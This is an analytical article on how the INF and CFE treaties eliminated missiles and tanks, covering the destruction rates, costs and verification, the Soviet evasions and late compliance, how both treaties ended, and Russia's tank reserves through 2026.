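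This loophole closed when the states signed the treaty. A state could still take equipment out of the area afterwards, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* explains that this did not lower its liability. The United States took many tanks home this way. According to another page of the OSIA history on the Federation's site, US holdings fell by 3,909 tanks between July 1992 and November 1995, at least 1,276 more than transfers and destruction can explain. By then the United States had already met its liability. If the negotiators had based liabilities on holdings at the start of the talks in March 1989, the Soviet Union would have gained much less by moving its weapons.

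### Tanks assigned to the navy

When it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union also left out of its data more than 6,000 weapons that were still west of the Urals, arguing that they belonged to organisations outside the treaty. It soon agreed to count some of them but continued to exclude almost 5,500, many of which belonged to three army divisions that it had transferred to coastal defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* describes the dispute.

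General Omelichev, the first deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, replied that the transfers had begun in 1987 in response to NATO's superiority at sea, and that naval forces had never been part of the talks. The other 21 signatories rejected this argument. They had the better case, because the treaty counted equipment on land in the treaty area and did not exempt tanks that belonged to a navy. Under the Soviet interpretation, any state could have kept its surplus by renaming the units that held it.

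### The two pledges of June 1991

The Soviet Union settled both disputes with two statements in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) was legally binding and dealt with the naval equipment. The other, by the Soviet representative in the Joint Consultative Group, was a political promise about the equipment in the east.

| | Legally binding statement | Political pledge |
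|---|---|---|
| Tanks to destroy or convert | 933 | 6,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles to destroy or convert | 972 | 1,500 |
| Artillery to destroy or convert | 1,080 (destruction only) | 7,000 |
| Place | Half on each side of the Urals | East of the Urals |
| Deadline | 40 months after entry into force | End of 1995 |
| Foreign inspection | In the west only | None |

Under the binding statement, the naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep their equipment, but the Soviet Union had to remove an equal number of weapons from its forces as a whole so that its total in Europe stayed within the treaty's limits. It also promised to turn 753 MT-LB carriers into look-alikes. The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep 1,701 personnel carriers outside the limits, as internal security equipment. Neither side had to give up its interpretation of the treaty, but the Soviet Union accepted that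 in future all other equipment on land would count towards the limits, whichever organisation held it.

Half of 933 tanks is 466.5, and American lawyers asked what the Soviet Union would do about the half tank. The Soviet negotiators called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to destroy or convert 467 in the west, leaving 466 for the east. *Reduction Years* gives the combined eastern total for both pledges as 15,993 items, one too many because it counts 467 tanks in the east as well as in the west.

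The drafters used "shall" in the binding statement and "will" in the political one. If the Soviet Union had broken the binding statement, the other states might have had grounds to leave the treaty. The political pledge covered far more weapons but had no such legal force. In it, the Soviet Union also promised not to store the equipment in "sets for military formations", meaning a division's full equipment kept together for crews to collect, so tanks, armoured vehicles and guns had to be stored separately.

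In the east, the Soviet Union only had to provide "sufficient visible evidence" of destruction. For the binding statement, American and Soviet negotiators agreed that this phrase meant evidence visible to satellites or observation aircraft, and gave other states no right to inspect on the ground. The Soviet Union had to announce the places and numbers in advance so that others knew where to look. Other states could see from satellite images that a row of tanks had lost their turrets, but they could not match serial numbers or check whether a crew had cut the breeches of the guns, as inspectors did in Europe.

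### Twelve years to keep a promise

Russia, which inherited most of the eastern equipment, was slow to start destroying it. In January 1995, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported "serious concern" to Congress about the pace of the work and the evidence for it. Later that year, according to the Jamestown Foundation, General Dmitri Kharchenko said Russia had destroyed 1,141 tanks, 608 armoured vehicles and 2,709 guns. That was 31 percent of the 14,500 items, but only 19 percent of the tanks. He asked for an extension to 1998 and argued that weather and neglect had made the remaining equipment useless.

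The other states largely accepted this argument at the May 1996 review conference. Russia could leave tanks and armoured vehicles outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open until they decayed, and then scrap them. It promised to provide documents as evidence and to invite foreign experts, at their own expense, to examine the vehicles before scrapping. The new deadline was 2000.

Leaving equipment to rust costs almost nothing, but it has no clear end point, so somebody has to judge when a rusty engine is beyond repair. The experts' visits therefore mattered more than they would have for tanks cut up with torches.

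When Russia fell behind again, NATO let it temporarily count up to 2,300 extra armoured combat vehicles in place of tanks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*. Lachowski (2008) writes in *Conventional arms control* that Russia had then "formally" complied. Boese reports in *CFE Review Conference Held; Russian Compliance Urged* that the parties recorded all 14,500 items as complete in 2001, although Russia still owed 2,300 tanks. Russia and Kazakhstan destroyed those tanks by June 2003, and the United States and its allies confirmed this. If Russia used the whole allowance, the final total was about 16,800 items, more than the Soviet Union had promised.

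The promise was kept seven and a half years late and on easier terms, and it covered only about a quarter as many weapons as the Soviet Union had moved. Russia drew on the stored equipment decades later. The binding statement was not carried out on time either. In late 1995, Russia and Ukraine were still arguing over how to divide the Black Sea Fleet and its land units, and Wallner notes that both would have exceeded their ceilings if those units had counted toward them. In 1996, Russia gave itself until 2000 for certain naval equipment too. Lack of money and the break-up of the Soviet Union seem to have affected the timing more than the legal status of each pledge did.

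### Exports outside Europe

A state could also sell its surplus to a country outside the treaty. Wallner calls "disarming Europe by arming other regions" morally questionable at best, even where the treaty allowed it. He wanted to address the problem with international rules on arms transfers.

The treaty did limit what a state could gain by selling equipment. Under the rule in the *Article IX* commentary, a state that exported counted tanks after signing still had to reduce the same number as before. Exports became an ordinary way to stay under the ceiling only after the reduction period. But Wallner reports that several states lowered their liabilities by using the exemption for equipment awaiting export. Russia stretched the rules further in 1995 by declaring several hundred weapons, most of them in the restricted flank zones, "designated for removal" from the treaty area, a category that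 did not exist in the treaty.

One defence of the exports is that the treaty was meant to prevent a surprise attack in Europe, and a tank in Egypt could not take part in one. The parties had never promised to reduce the world's supply of tanks. This defence rebuts the charge of cheating but not Wallner's objection, because the buyer could use the tank in a war of its own.

Poorer states also had a practical reason to sell. Belarus stopped destroying equipment in February 1995, saying it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to cut them up, and that it expected Western help. A joint protest by the NATO states had no effect. Belarus resumed destruction in October, after Germany's foreign minister had assured it of support and the first technical assistance had arrived.

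## How much was destroyed, how fast and at what cost

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the last of their 2,692 declared missiles in May 1991, within the INF Treaty's deadline. The CFE states had far more to destroy and almost finished on time. By mid-November 1995, according to Wallner, they had reduced 47,424 items, or 95 percent of what the treaty required.

### Missiles

The Soviet Union destroyed the first missile, an SS-20, on 22 July 1988, and the last, another SS-20, on 12 May 1991. Between those dates the Soviet Union and the United States together destroyed an average of 2.6 missiles a day, or about 7.5 items a day counting launchers and other listed equipment.

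Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, gives running totals for the end of each treaty year, which ran from June to May. Together with the figures for each type in the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site, they give these yearly numbers:

| Missiles destroyed | 1988–89 | 1989–90 | 1990–91 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing IA | 160 | 9 | 0 | 169 |
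| Pershing II | 34 | 72 | 128 | 234 |
| BGM-109G cruise missile | 130 | 90 | 223 | 443 |
| All American missiles | 324 | 171 | 351 | 846 |
| All Soviet missiles | 945 | 701 | 200 | 1,846 |

The OSIA history lists all 169 Pershing IAs as destroyed in the first year, but the last one burned in July 1989, and Harahan's total implies that at most 160 were destroyed before June.

The Soviet Union destroyed half its INF missiles in the first year because more than half were shorter-range types, which had to be destroyed within 18 months. It destroyed all 718 SS-12s in just under a year, about two a day, and finished the SS-23s a month before the deadline. The United States had only 169 shorter-range missiles and finished them almost five months early. It left 41 percent of its total to the final year. Its Pershing IIs and cruise missiles had to leave their European bases in whole units, so it destroyed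 them in bursts, with quiet months in between.

### Tanks, guns and aircraft

The CFE treaty required states to complete 25 percent of their reductions by November 1993, 60 percent by November 1994 and all of them by November 1995. Every state met the first target, according to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997), but GAO warned in December 1993 that the Eastern states would have to work faster to meet the next two. By November 1994 the parties had completed more than 70 percent of the total reductions, about 35,000 items. The Eastern states still lagged in March 1995, with 70 percent of their share done, compared with 90 percent for the NATO states.

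Wallner's final figures are close to the liabilities that the two groups had at signature:

| Class | Liability at signature | Reduced by mid-November 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 19,140 | 18,295 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 17,580 | 17,435 |
| Artillery | 9,287 | 9,349 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,572 | 2,096 |
| Attack helicopters | 0 | 249 |
| All classes | 47,579 | 47,424 |

If 47,424 items were 95 percent of the requirement, the requirement had grown to about 49,900. The break-up of the Soviet Union probably caused much of the increase, since it created new liabilities for aircraft and helicopters.

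Over the 40 months the parties reduced an average of 39 items a day, 15 times the rate for INF missiles. The capacity to destroy equipment was not the main limit. Three sites working as fast as the Polish crew that smashed 43 tanks in three days could have matched that average, and Russia alone had ten.

At the review conference in May 1996, the parties announced a higher total of more than 58,000 reductions, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site. Some states had missed the deadline, and others, such as Poland and Romania, kept destroying weapons they no longer wanted. But the two totals can hardly count the same things, because going from 47,424 to 58,000 in six months would have required 58 reductions a day, 50% faster than before the deadline. The larger figure probably includes earlier voluntary reductions that Wallner left out.

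### Inspectors' time

The time inspectors spent on each item can only be estimated, because the histories do not give the average length of a visit. If ten inspectors spent a week on each of the 129 American and 64 Soviet elimination visits, the total was about 13,500 inspector-days, which is five per missile, or fewer than two per item across all the listed equipment. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts more elimination inspections, 137 American and 109 Soviet, which on the same assumptions would mean more than six inspector-days per missile.

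Tanks took less inspection time because crews presented them in larger batches. A full team of nine that stayed four days to watch the 43 tanks at Dabrowa Gornicza would have spent 0.8 inspector-days on each. Checking items before and after destruction took even less time. Two one-day visits by nine inspectors would have come to about 0.3 inspector-days for each of the 53 items at Szabadszallas.

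Wallner counted 2,351 CFE inspections of every kind up to November 1995. If each had taken nine people two days, inspections would have required about 0.9 inspector-days for every item reduced. This is a rough upper limit for the whole treaty, because it includes time spent at ordinary bases.

### What destruction cost

The US Army and Air Force spent $128 million destroying their INF missiles between 1988 and 1991, according to Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*. Pershings accounted for 84 percent of that, or about $267,000 each, compared with about $46,000 for each cruise missile. Krass attributes much of the expense to flying the Pershing stages home from West Germany. That cannot explain the whole difference, because cruise missiles also came home from Europe. Burning and crushing two solid-fuel stages probably cost more than draining a cruise missile and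 sawing it in half.

CFE weapons were much cheaper to destroy, but the estimates vary widely:

| Work | Estimate and period | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, about 11,000 items | Over DM 100 million (published 1997) | Over DM 9,000 |
| The same, higher estimate | DM 864 million, spent 1991–94 | DM 79,000 |
| Belarus, 3,758 items | $33 million (about 1993) | $8,800 |
| Ukraine, one T-54 tank | August 1992 | Over 7,000 rubles |
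| Ukraine, one personnel carrier | August 1992 | Over 4,000 rubles |
| Russia, about 10,000 items left east of the Urals | $21 million (late 1995) | $2,100 |

The lower German figure is Wallner's. The higher one, equal to slightly more than $500 million, comes from *The Cost of Disarmament* (Kopte, Renner and Wilke, 1996). Neither source breaks its figure down. The higher figure may include storage, guarding and transport, which would have been expensive for a country that had just inherited the East German army's equipment. It is hard to reconcile with the same article's estimate of $1–2 billion for dismantling and scrapping weapons across all the CFE states, since Germany had less than a quarter of the items. For the cutting itself, Wallner's figure looks more plausible because it is close to what Belarus expected to pay.

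Ruble figures are even less reliable because of inflation. Kopte and colleagues equate 90 to 95 billion rubles in 1992 prices with roughly $6 billion, but call such conversions somewhat arbitrary. At that rate, destroying a Ukrainian tank cost about $450, a twentieth of the Belarusian average. A difference that large reflects exchange rates and accounting more than differences in how the tanks were cut up.

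The Italian contractors at Buccino destroyed the 632 American M-47 tanks between 28 January and 12 November 1993, a little over two a day. Before the treaty took effect, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that destroying up to 1,000 American weapons would cost $5–30 million in 1991 dollars, in a memorandum included in Woolsey's *Some Reasonable and Decent Fences*. At that rate, the Buccino tanks would have cost between $3 million and $19 million to destroy, on top of the $1 million that the Defense Department paid to have them finished early.

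The OSIA history compares the methods of destruction but does not give a price for each. Torches were cheap, while explosives and heated presses were too expensive or inefficient for anyone to adopt. Colonel Malinowski called Poland's wrecking ball "not very costly" and "very efficient", but it needed a gantry and a special pad, so it made most sense for a state with many vehicles to destroy.

Kopte and colleagues report that NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee concluded in late 1994 that destroying surplus equipment was cheaper than mothballing it. That comparison assumes the owner would maintain the stored equipment, and a government willing to let its tanks rust could spend less than it would on either option.

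### What verification cost

Verifying the INF Treaty cost the United States more than destroying its own missiles. Krass cites a 1992 estimate of $490 million for 13 years of monitoring, almost four times the $128 million spent on destruction. The monitoring also covered the Soviet missiles, which outnumbered the American ones by more than two to one.

The largest avoidable expense was probably portal monitoring, the permanent watch on factory gates. GAO estimated that it cost $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars, while a short-notice inspection cost about $60,000. The United States could have made more than 200 short-notice inspections for the cost of one year of portal monitoring, had the treaty allowed that many. Krass doubts that portal monitoring was worth the extra cost. But short-notice inspections could not have replaced it, because they could not have checked the missiles leaving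 Votkinsk.

Planners first estimated that INF inspections would require up to 400 people and over $120 million a year, according to the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site. OSIA had only 241 staff at the end of 1990, when the INF Treaty was still its main task. Preparations for other treaties raised that to 517 a year later and to more than 840 by the end of 1996. Willford attributes much of the growth in 1991 to the CFE Treaty, which had six official languages and required many more inspections. The agency's European branch alone grew from 20 people to 120.

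American spending on the CFE Treaty was also lower than forecast. CBO had forecast an average of $55–165 million a year for the first 44 months. Destruction and verification together cost $60.2 million in the 1992 fiscal year and $38.5 million in 1993, with $36.2 million projected for 1994, an average of $45 million a year. Krass attributes the low cost partly to inspectors working only in Europe, sharing teams with allies and usually visiting a reduction site only before and after the cutting.

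The official figures leave out some costs. OSIA's budget excluded most of the pay of its military staff, on the grounds that the armed forces would have employed them anyway. The figures also omit the cost of satellites, because the intelligence agencies refused to estimate how much of their work was for arms control.

### Why some reductions were late

#### Dividing the Soviet liability

After the Tashkent agreement of May 1992, each Soviet successor state had its own holdings and ceilings, so their reduction liabilities did not have to add up to the Soviet Union's. The liabilities they declared that December fell short of the Soviet total for tanks and armoured combat vehicles but, according to *Reduction Years*, exceeded it by 68 artillery pieces, 401 aircraft and 115 helicopters.

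Equipment that no state would claim explains part of the shortfall. A tank that no state declared was not counted in any state's holdings, so it did not add to the number of tanks any state had to destroy.

The excess probably arose because splitting a country can increase the total reductions required. Suppose a country with a ceiling of 200 helicopters owns 190, so it doesn't have to reduce. It then splits into two states with ceilings of 100 each. If one takes 120 helicopters and the other 70, the first has to reduce by 20, even though the second is 30 below its limit.

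Two years of talks in the JCG cut the tank shortfall from 1,789 to 539 by November 1994. The shortfall as a whole "decreased", according to the history, but the shortfall in armoured combat vehicles grew from 819 to 1,394, in large part because of Armenia and Azerbaijan.

#### Armenia and Azerbaijan

Armenia and Azerbaijan were at war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Both reported more equipment than the Tashkent ceilings allowed but had declared no obligation to reduce it. They wanted credit for weapons lost in battle, which the treaty rules did not allow until the JCG relaxed them in July 1995. Inspectors could not safely visit the combat zones to check these losses.

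Shortly after the final deadline, Armenia was 65 armoured combat vehicles over its limit, and Azerbaijan was over by 615 such vehicles and 58 artillery pieces, according to the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site. These surpluses hardly affected the balance between NATO and the East, and the former Soviet states as a group were below their ceilings in every class. The surpluses mattered more locally, because Azerbaijan's was about ten times Armenia's and the two were each other's most likely opponents.

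#### Belarus

Belarus had ten million people and a collapsing economy, and the Tashkent agreement had left it with 3,457 tanks. Rules allowing cheaper cutting did not lower the cost of destruction enough, so in 1993 Belarus asked the United States for money. The United States did not respond at first because it did not want to set a precedent of paying every successor state to destroy its tanks. Belarus then proposed a voluntary support fund, which only Russia and Ukraine actively backed, according to the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site.

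In March 1994, Belarusian officials threatened to declare that circumstances beyond their control prevented further reductions. Later that month, the United States promised $5 million each to Belarus and Ukraine. Belarus's share covered about 15 percent of its estimated costs and kept the reductions going for the rest of the year. In February 1995, President Lukashenka halted them, calling the cost "economically unjust". That year Belarus still had 548 tanks, 446 armoured combat vehicles and 88 aircraft to reduce.

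On 17 November 1995, all 30 parties, including Belarus, issued a statement naming the states in breach. Ten days later Belarus submitted a plan to finish by 26 April 1996, a date it also missed. The history credits Belarus's change of course to both the statement and American and German promises of money.

Belarus was poor, but it also had a reason to give a high estimate of its costs, since it was asking others to pay them. Its figure of $8,800 per item was four times what Russia expected to spend on each weapon left in the east, where no foreign inspectors watched and the detailed cutting rules did not apply.

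### Cuts that states would have made anyway

Most of the INF eliminations would probably not have happened by 1991 without the treaty. The Soviet Union's 155 SS-4s and SS-5s were old missiles that the SS-20 was replacing, but the SS-20 and the Pershing II were among the most modern weapons of their kind. Scrapping the missiles also saved money. Krass cites a GAO estimate that ending the Pershing II programme would save about $1.2 billion by September 1995, more than nine times the cost of destroying all the American missiles.

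It is harder to say what the CFE Treaty caused, because armies were shrinking all over Europe. The OSIA history itself cautions that states made their excess cuts for economic, strategic and military reasons, and not to comply with the treaty. Comparing the fall in holdings with what the treaty required gives a rough idea of how much it could explain:

| | Fall in holdings, July 1992 to November 1995 | Required reduction | Required share of the fall |
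|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8,128 | 2,382 | 29% |
| Germany | 13,701 | About 11,000 | 80% |
| Former Soviet states | 31,499 | 19,689 | 63% |

The American and Soviet requirements date from signature, so the percentages are approximate. They also credit the treaty with all the required cuts, some of which states might have made without it. The United States withdrew forces for the Gulf War and then reduced its army after the Cold War. In 1991, CBO pointed out that the United States could comply without disbanding any units in Europe, by drawing on stored reserves. CBO treated a cut to 100,000 American troops in Europe as a separate choice, which would save up to $14 billion a year. By November 1995, the United States had 107,166 troops there.

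Armies shrank even when no treaty forced them to. A companion agreement, CFE 1A, let each state set its own ceiling on military personnel, and most chose high ones. Russia set its ceiling at 1,450,000 and reported 818,471 personnel in November 1995, 44 percent below it. Lack of money and the end of the Cold War were enough to shrink the Russian army.

Russia's equipment gives better evidence of what the treaty achieved. By the deadline, Russia had met its reduction liabilities west of the Urals, excluding the disputed equipment of the Black Sea Fleet. East of the Urals, where it had made only a political pledge and allowed no inspections, it had destroyed 31 percent of what it promised. Money was short in both regions, but Russia finished the legally binding, inspected work and put off most of the rest. Poverty and the end of the Cold War made the tanks surplus, but the treaty seems to have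 determined which ones Russia destroyed first.

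## What remained after the treaties ended

Both treaties broke down after their parties had finished most of the destruction. Russia stopped applying the CFE Treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that it considered a violation. The former parties could then legally build these weapons without limit. The missiles and tanks they had destroyed were still scrap, but the lasting value of destroying them depended on what else the parties had kept and how fast they could build replacements.

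### How Russia left the CFE Treaty

The CFE ceilings applied to two groups of states, and one group had dissolved before the treaty entered into force. In November 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul that set limits for each country instead. One limit covered the country's own forces, and another covered all ground equipment on its territory, including equipment belonging to foreign armies.

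Russia gained the right to keep more equipment in the Caucasus and in return agreed to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. NATO's members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had withdrawn them. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified it, so it never entered into force, and the old group ceilings still applied.

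Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in December 2007. The treaty let a state withdraw after 150 days' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia complained that NATO had no good reason to delay ratification, that the Baltic states were outside both versions of the treaty, and that the inspections were too intrusive. It also argued that NATO's enlargement could take the alliance over the treaty's limits. The fact sheet calls this argument false, because the limits applied to the original Western group, not to NATO. That is legally correct, but Russia's argument had some basis, because Poland's tanks still counted toward the Eastern group's ceiling after it joined NATO in 1999.

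NATO's members kept sending Russia their data for four years. They stopped in November 2011 but continued to exchange data with the other parties. Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary.

### The dispute over the 9M729

The INF Treaty ended over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile fired from a mobile launcher. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the American case. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia began developing the missile in secret, "probably by the mid-2000s". Russia was already unhappy with the treaty. In March 2005 its defence minister sounded out his American counterpart about a possible Russian withdrawal, according to a post listed in Arms Control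 Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*.

Coats said that Russia had split the flight tests to disguise the missile's purpose. Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a missile that the treaty banned.

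The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. The Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 but made no progress. After the United States published the missile's designation, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its longest flight had been under 480 kilometres.

In January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range. In exchange, the United States would show that its Mk 41 launchers in Romania, built for missile defence, could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. Russia then showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press. American officials objected that no one could determine the missile's range from its canister.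 A demonstration flight would not have established the maximum range either, because Russia could have filled the fuel tank only partly.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, probably before development of the 9M729 began. Extending inspections beyond 2001 might not have exposed the missile, since inspectors could visit only listed sites. A right to open a disputed missile and measure its fuel tank and engine would have been more useful than another decade of visits to old SS-20 bases.

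The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. President Trump had also cited China, which the treaty did not bind, as a reason to leave. On 18 August the US military fired a cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher on land, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The test gave some support to Russia's complaint that the Mk 41 launchers at the US base in Romania could fire such missiles, although the launcher in the test was on a trailer and not at the base.

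### New missiles after 2019

After the INF Treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles on land unless the United States did so first. NATO gave this moratorium little weight because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. On 4 August 2025, Russia's foreign ministry announced that the moratorium no longer bound Russia. The ministry cited American deployments, including the Typhon, a land-based cruise missile launcher that the US Army had sent to the Philippines in 2024.

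By then Russia had used a new missile with a range the INF Treaty had banned. In November 2024 it fired an Oreshnik ballistic missile, carrying 36 inert projectiles, at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, puts the missile's probable range at around 3,500 kilometres with up to six nuclear warheads. His team used satellite images to identify its likely base in Belarus, a former airfield near Krichev, five kilometres from the Russian border. In September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of an Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*).

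European states are building their own missiles to strike deep inside Russia. Most are due from 2027, according to YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026).

Destroying missiles under the INF Treaty did not remove Russia's ability to build new ones. The treaty allowed intercontinental missiles, so Russia kept the factories and engineers it later needed for the Oreshnik. Lewis describes the Oreshnik as the first two stages of an intercontinental missile, similar to the Yars, with a new payload. Soviet engineers had made the SS-20 in much the same way, from two stages of the intercontinental SS-16.

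The Oreshnik is also linked to the RS-26, which Lewis and Stein call a "treaty-skirting missile" in *The Oreshnik IRBM* (2024). Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in 2012, reportedly with a light payload, and later just over 2,000 kilometres. The INF Treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as its longest test flight, so the RS-26 counted as intercontinental and was legal.

About 25 years passed between the destruction of the last SS-20 in 1991 and the first deployment of the 9M729, which the Congressional Research Service dates to December 2016. No public estimate suggests that Russia has rebuilt a ballistic missile force close in size to the 654 SS-20s it gave up.

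### The tanks that Russia still had

The tanks destroyed under the CFE Treaty do not appear to have returned to service either. The treaty required the Soviet Union to cut 7,575 tanks, slightly more than the 7,342 that Russia had in storage when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. If the Soviet successor states had stored their surplus tanks instead of destroying them, Russia might have had a much larger reserve, though Ukraine and Belarus would have owned some of the tanks and others would have rusted away.

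Stored tanks were very useful to Russia, supplying most of the replacements for the tanks it lost. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has drained 72% of its Cold War tank reserve* reports about 4,400 visually confirmed Russian tank losses by mid-2026 and new production of about 250 T-90Ms a year. An analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, told the South China Morning Post that Russia had put 1,000 to 1,500 more tanks into service in the year to early 2024, of which at most 200 were new. In 2024, Russia lost around 1,400 tanks and refurbished or built more than 1,500, according to IISS figures in The Lowdown Blog's *Negotiations Effect?* (2025).

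Other weapons came out of storage too. Ukrainian News reported that by 2025, about 5,000 of 11,200 stored personnel carriers and 9,119 of 23,602 stored artillery pieces remained.

#### How many stored tanks are left

Most public counts come from people who study commercial satellite photographs. The analyst cited most often posts under the name Jompy. The estimates differ widely, especially on the tanks' condition:

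| Source and date | Tanks in storage | Tanks judged usable |
|---|---|---|
| Commentator quoted in July 2025 | 4,000 | Most of them |
| Jompy, October 2025 | 2,478 | 92 in "decent condition" |
| IISS, 2026 | About 2,100 | No figure |
| Jompy, June 2026 | 2,088 | 851 worth restoring |

Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) published both the commentator's figure and the opposite claim, that only scrap was left. Litnarovych's *From 7,342 to 92* gives Jompy's October assessment, and www1.ru's *Number of T-90M "Proryv" Tanks in Russian Service Named* (2026) reports the IISS count.

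Jompy's total fell by 390 between October and June, yet the number of tanks he considered usable rose ninefold. He probably used a looser standard, since a tank in poor condition may still be worth restoring. Defence Blog's *Satellite imagery suggests Russia's tank reserve is nearly gone* explains how he reached 851 usable tanks. He left out 440 T-64s, a model Russia hardly uses, and 50 tanks at a transit base. He also excluded about 200 T-62s and 250 older T-72s that had not moved while crews took other tanks away. That leaves about 1,150, so he must have excluded about 300 more, mainly T-72Bs and T-80s that he thinks mechanics have stripped for parts.

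These are reasonable inferences, but a photograph shows only that a tank has not moved. Russia has restored tanks that looked beyond repair, such as the T-72As whose engines it had once written off. In the 1990s Russia argued that weather and neglect were enough to make tanks useless, but the T-72As suggest that neglect is much less reliable than cutting tanks up with a torch.

If Russia kept removing tanks at the pace of those eight months, the 851 would last about a year and a half. After that, Russia would depend on new production and repairs to damaged tanks.

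#### A larger army with a smaller reserve

Russia has more tanks in service than before the invasion, despite its losses. The IISS counts about 3,460, compared with around 3,000 before. Euromaidan Press' *Russia may soon have more tanks than pre-war* calculates that the number could soon reach 4,700: 3,000 original tanks, plus 1,000 new and 5,100 refurbished, minus 4,400 lost. That is probably too high, because it includes tanks still waiting for repair and leaves out losses that nobody has photographed.

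In February 2025 the IISS forecast that Russia would not have enough tanks for effective offensives after early 2026, according to European Security & Defence (2025). The IISS assumed that Russia would keep fighting as it had in 2024. Instead, Russia began attacking mainly with infantry to protect its tanks from drones. Euromaidan Press says tank losses fell from dozens a day to about one. The IISS estimate for 2024 works out to about four a day, so the fall was probably smaller.

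Russia is now refilling some of its depots. In October 2026, new T-90Ms were among the vehicles arriving at the 22nd storage base, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Replenishes Stockpiles With New and Refurbished Armored Vehicles and Artillery* (2026). Militarnyi's *Russia Replenishes Military Equipment Stocks* (2026) reports that up to 300 new or refurbished tanks and infantry fighting vehicles stood at the 349th base by December. It describes the base as almost empty in August 2024, but Jompy's June count included about 250 old T-72s there, so "almost empty" may mean that the remaining tanks were unwanted.

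At 250 tanks a year, Russia would need about 30 years to build 7,575. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union built roughly 3,000 a year in the mid-1980s, enough to replace that many in two and a half years. The CFE treaty did not limit production, and its reductions became harder to reverse mainly because Russia's tank industry shrank after 1991.

#### Did these tanks come from Europe?

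Some of the stored tanks may be among the 16,400 that the Soviet Union moved east of the Urals before it signed the CFE Treaty. Public records do not show how many. Even if all 6,466 tanks it later promised to destroy in the east had come from this group, 9,934 would have been left, more than Russia's whole reserve in 2022. The moved tanks could therefore make up any share of that reserve, from none to all of it.

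The tanks' models and locations do not show whether they were part of the move. Most of the stored models date from before 1990, so they could have been, but the Soviet army also had older tanks in Siberia and the Far East. The 349th base is in Altai Krai, in Siberia, but Russia could have sent tanks there at any time. A list of serial numbers for everything that crossed the Urals would have let later investigators trace individual tanks.

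A substantial number likely came from Europe, because the Soviet Union put 8,400 of the moved tanks directly into storage and could scrap its worst tanks first. But nobody can reliably estimate the percentage.

### What other governments could no longer see

After 2007, other governments could no longer insist on Russia's yearly unit-by-unit equipment lists or on inspections to check them. They had to rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence.

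Satellite images can show the rows of vehicles at the 349th base, but not their serial numbers or what is inside a closed shed. In October 2026, for example, Militarnyi could not say whether vehicles arriving at the base came from factories or other depots. Unit-by-unit data from the factories and depots might have answered this.

The old CFE rules would still have left gaps. They did not apply at bases in Siberia. A tank also counted whether or not its engine ran, so the yearly lists would not have shown whether 851 tanks were usable or only 92.

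### Lasting cuts and broken promises

Supporters of the CFE Treaty can point to the fall in tank numbers. The parties held 58,282 tanks when they signed the treaty. They later held fewer than 25,000, against a combined ceiling of 40,000, according to an undated NATO statement apparently written shortly before Russia suspended the treaty. States made many of these cuts for their own reasons, but because they had destroyed so many of the tanks, they could not quickly reverse the cuts when relations worsened.

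The case against the treaties is that they restrained only governments that wanted to comply. In 2017 an American official, Thomas Shannon, called it "unacceptable" that the United States should obey the INF Treaty while Russia violated it. NATO's members likewise kept observing the CFE limits after Russia stopped. Neither treaty prevented Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

That criticism is fair about the continuing promises, which Russia could break or abandon when they became inconvenient, but not about the destruction already completed. In 2022 Russia was no longer willing to accept CFE limits, yet it still could not use the tanks it had cut up in the 1990s. It is harder to judge how much this mattered, because Russia had kept enough tanks to fight for more than four years.

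### CFE methods in a Ukraine settlement

Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, proposes drawing on the treaty's definitions, weapon categories and inspection procedures for a ceasefire in Ukraine. Simonet, a former adviser to the French delegation at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, credits the treaty with helping to eliminate more than 72,000 items and enabling more than 5,500 inspections over 20 years.

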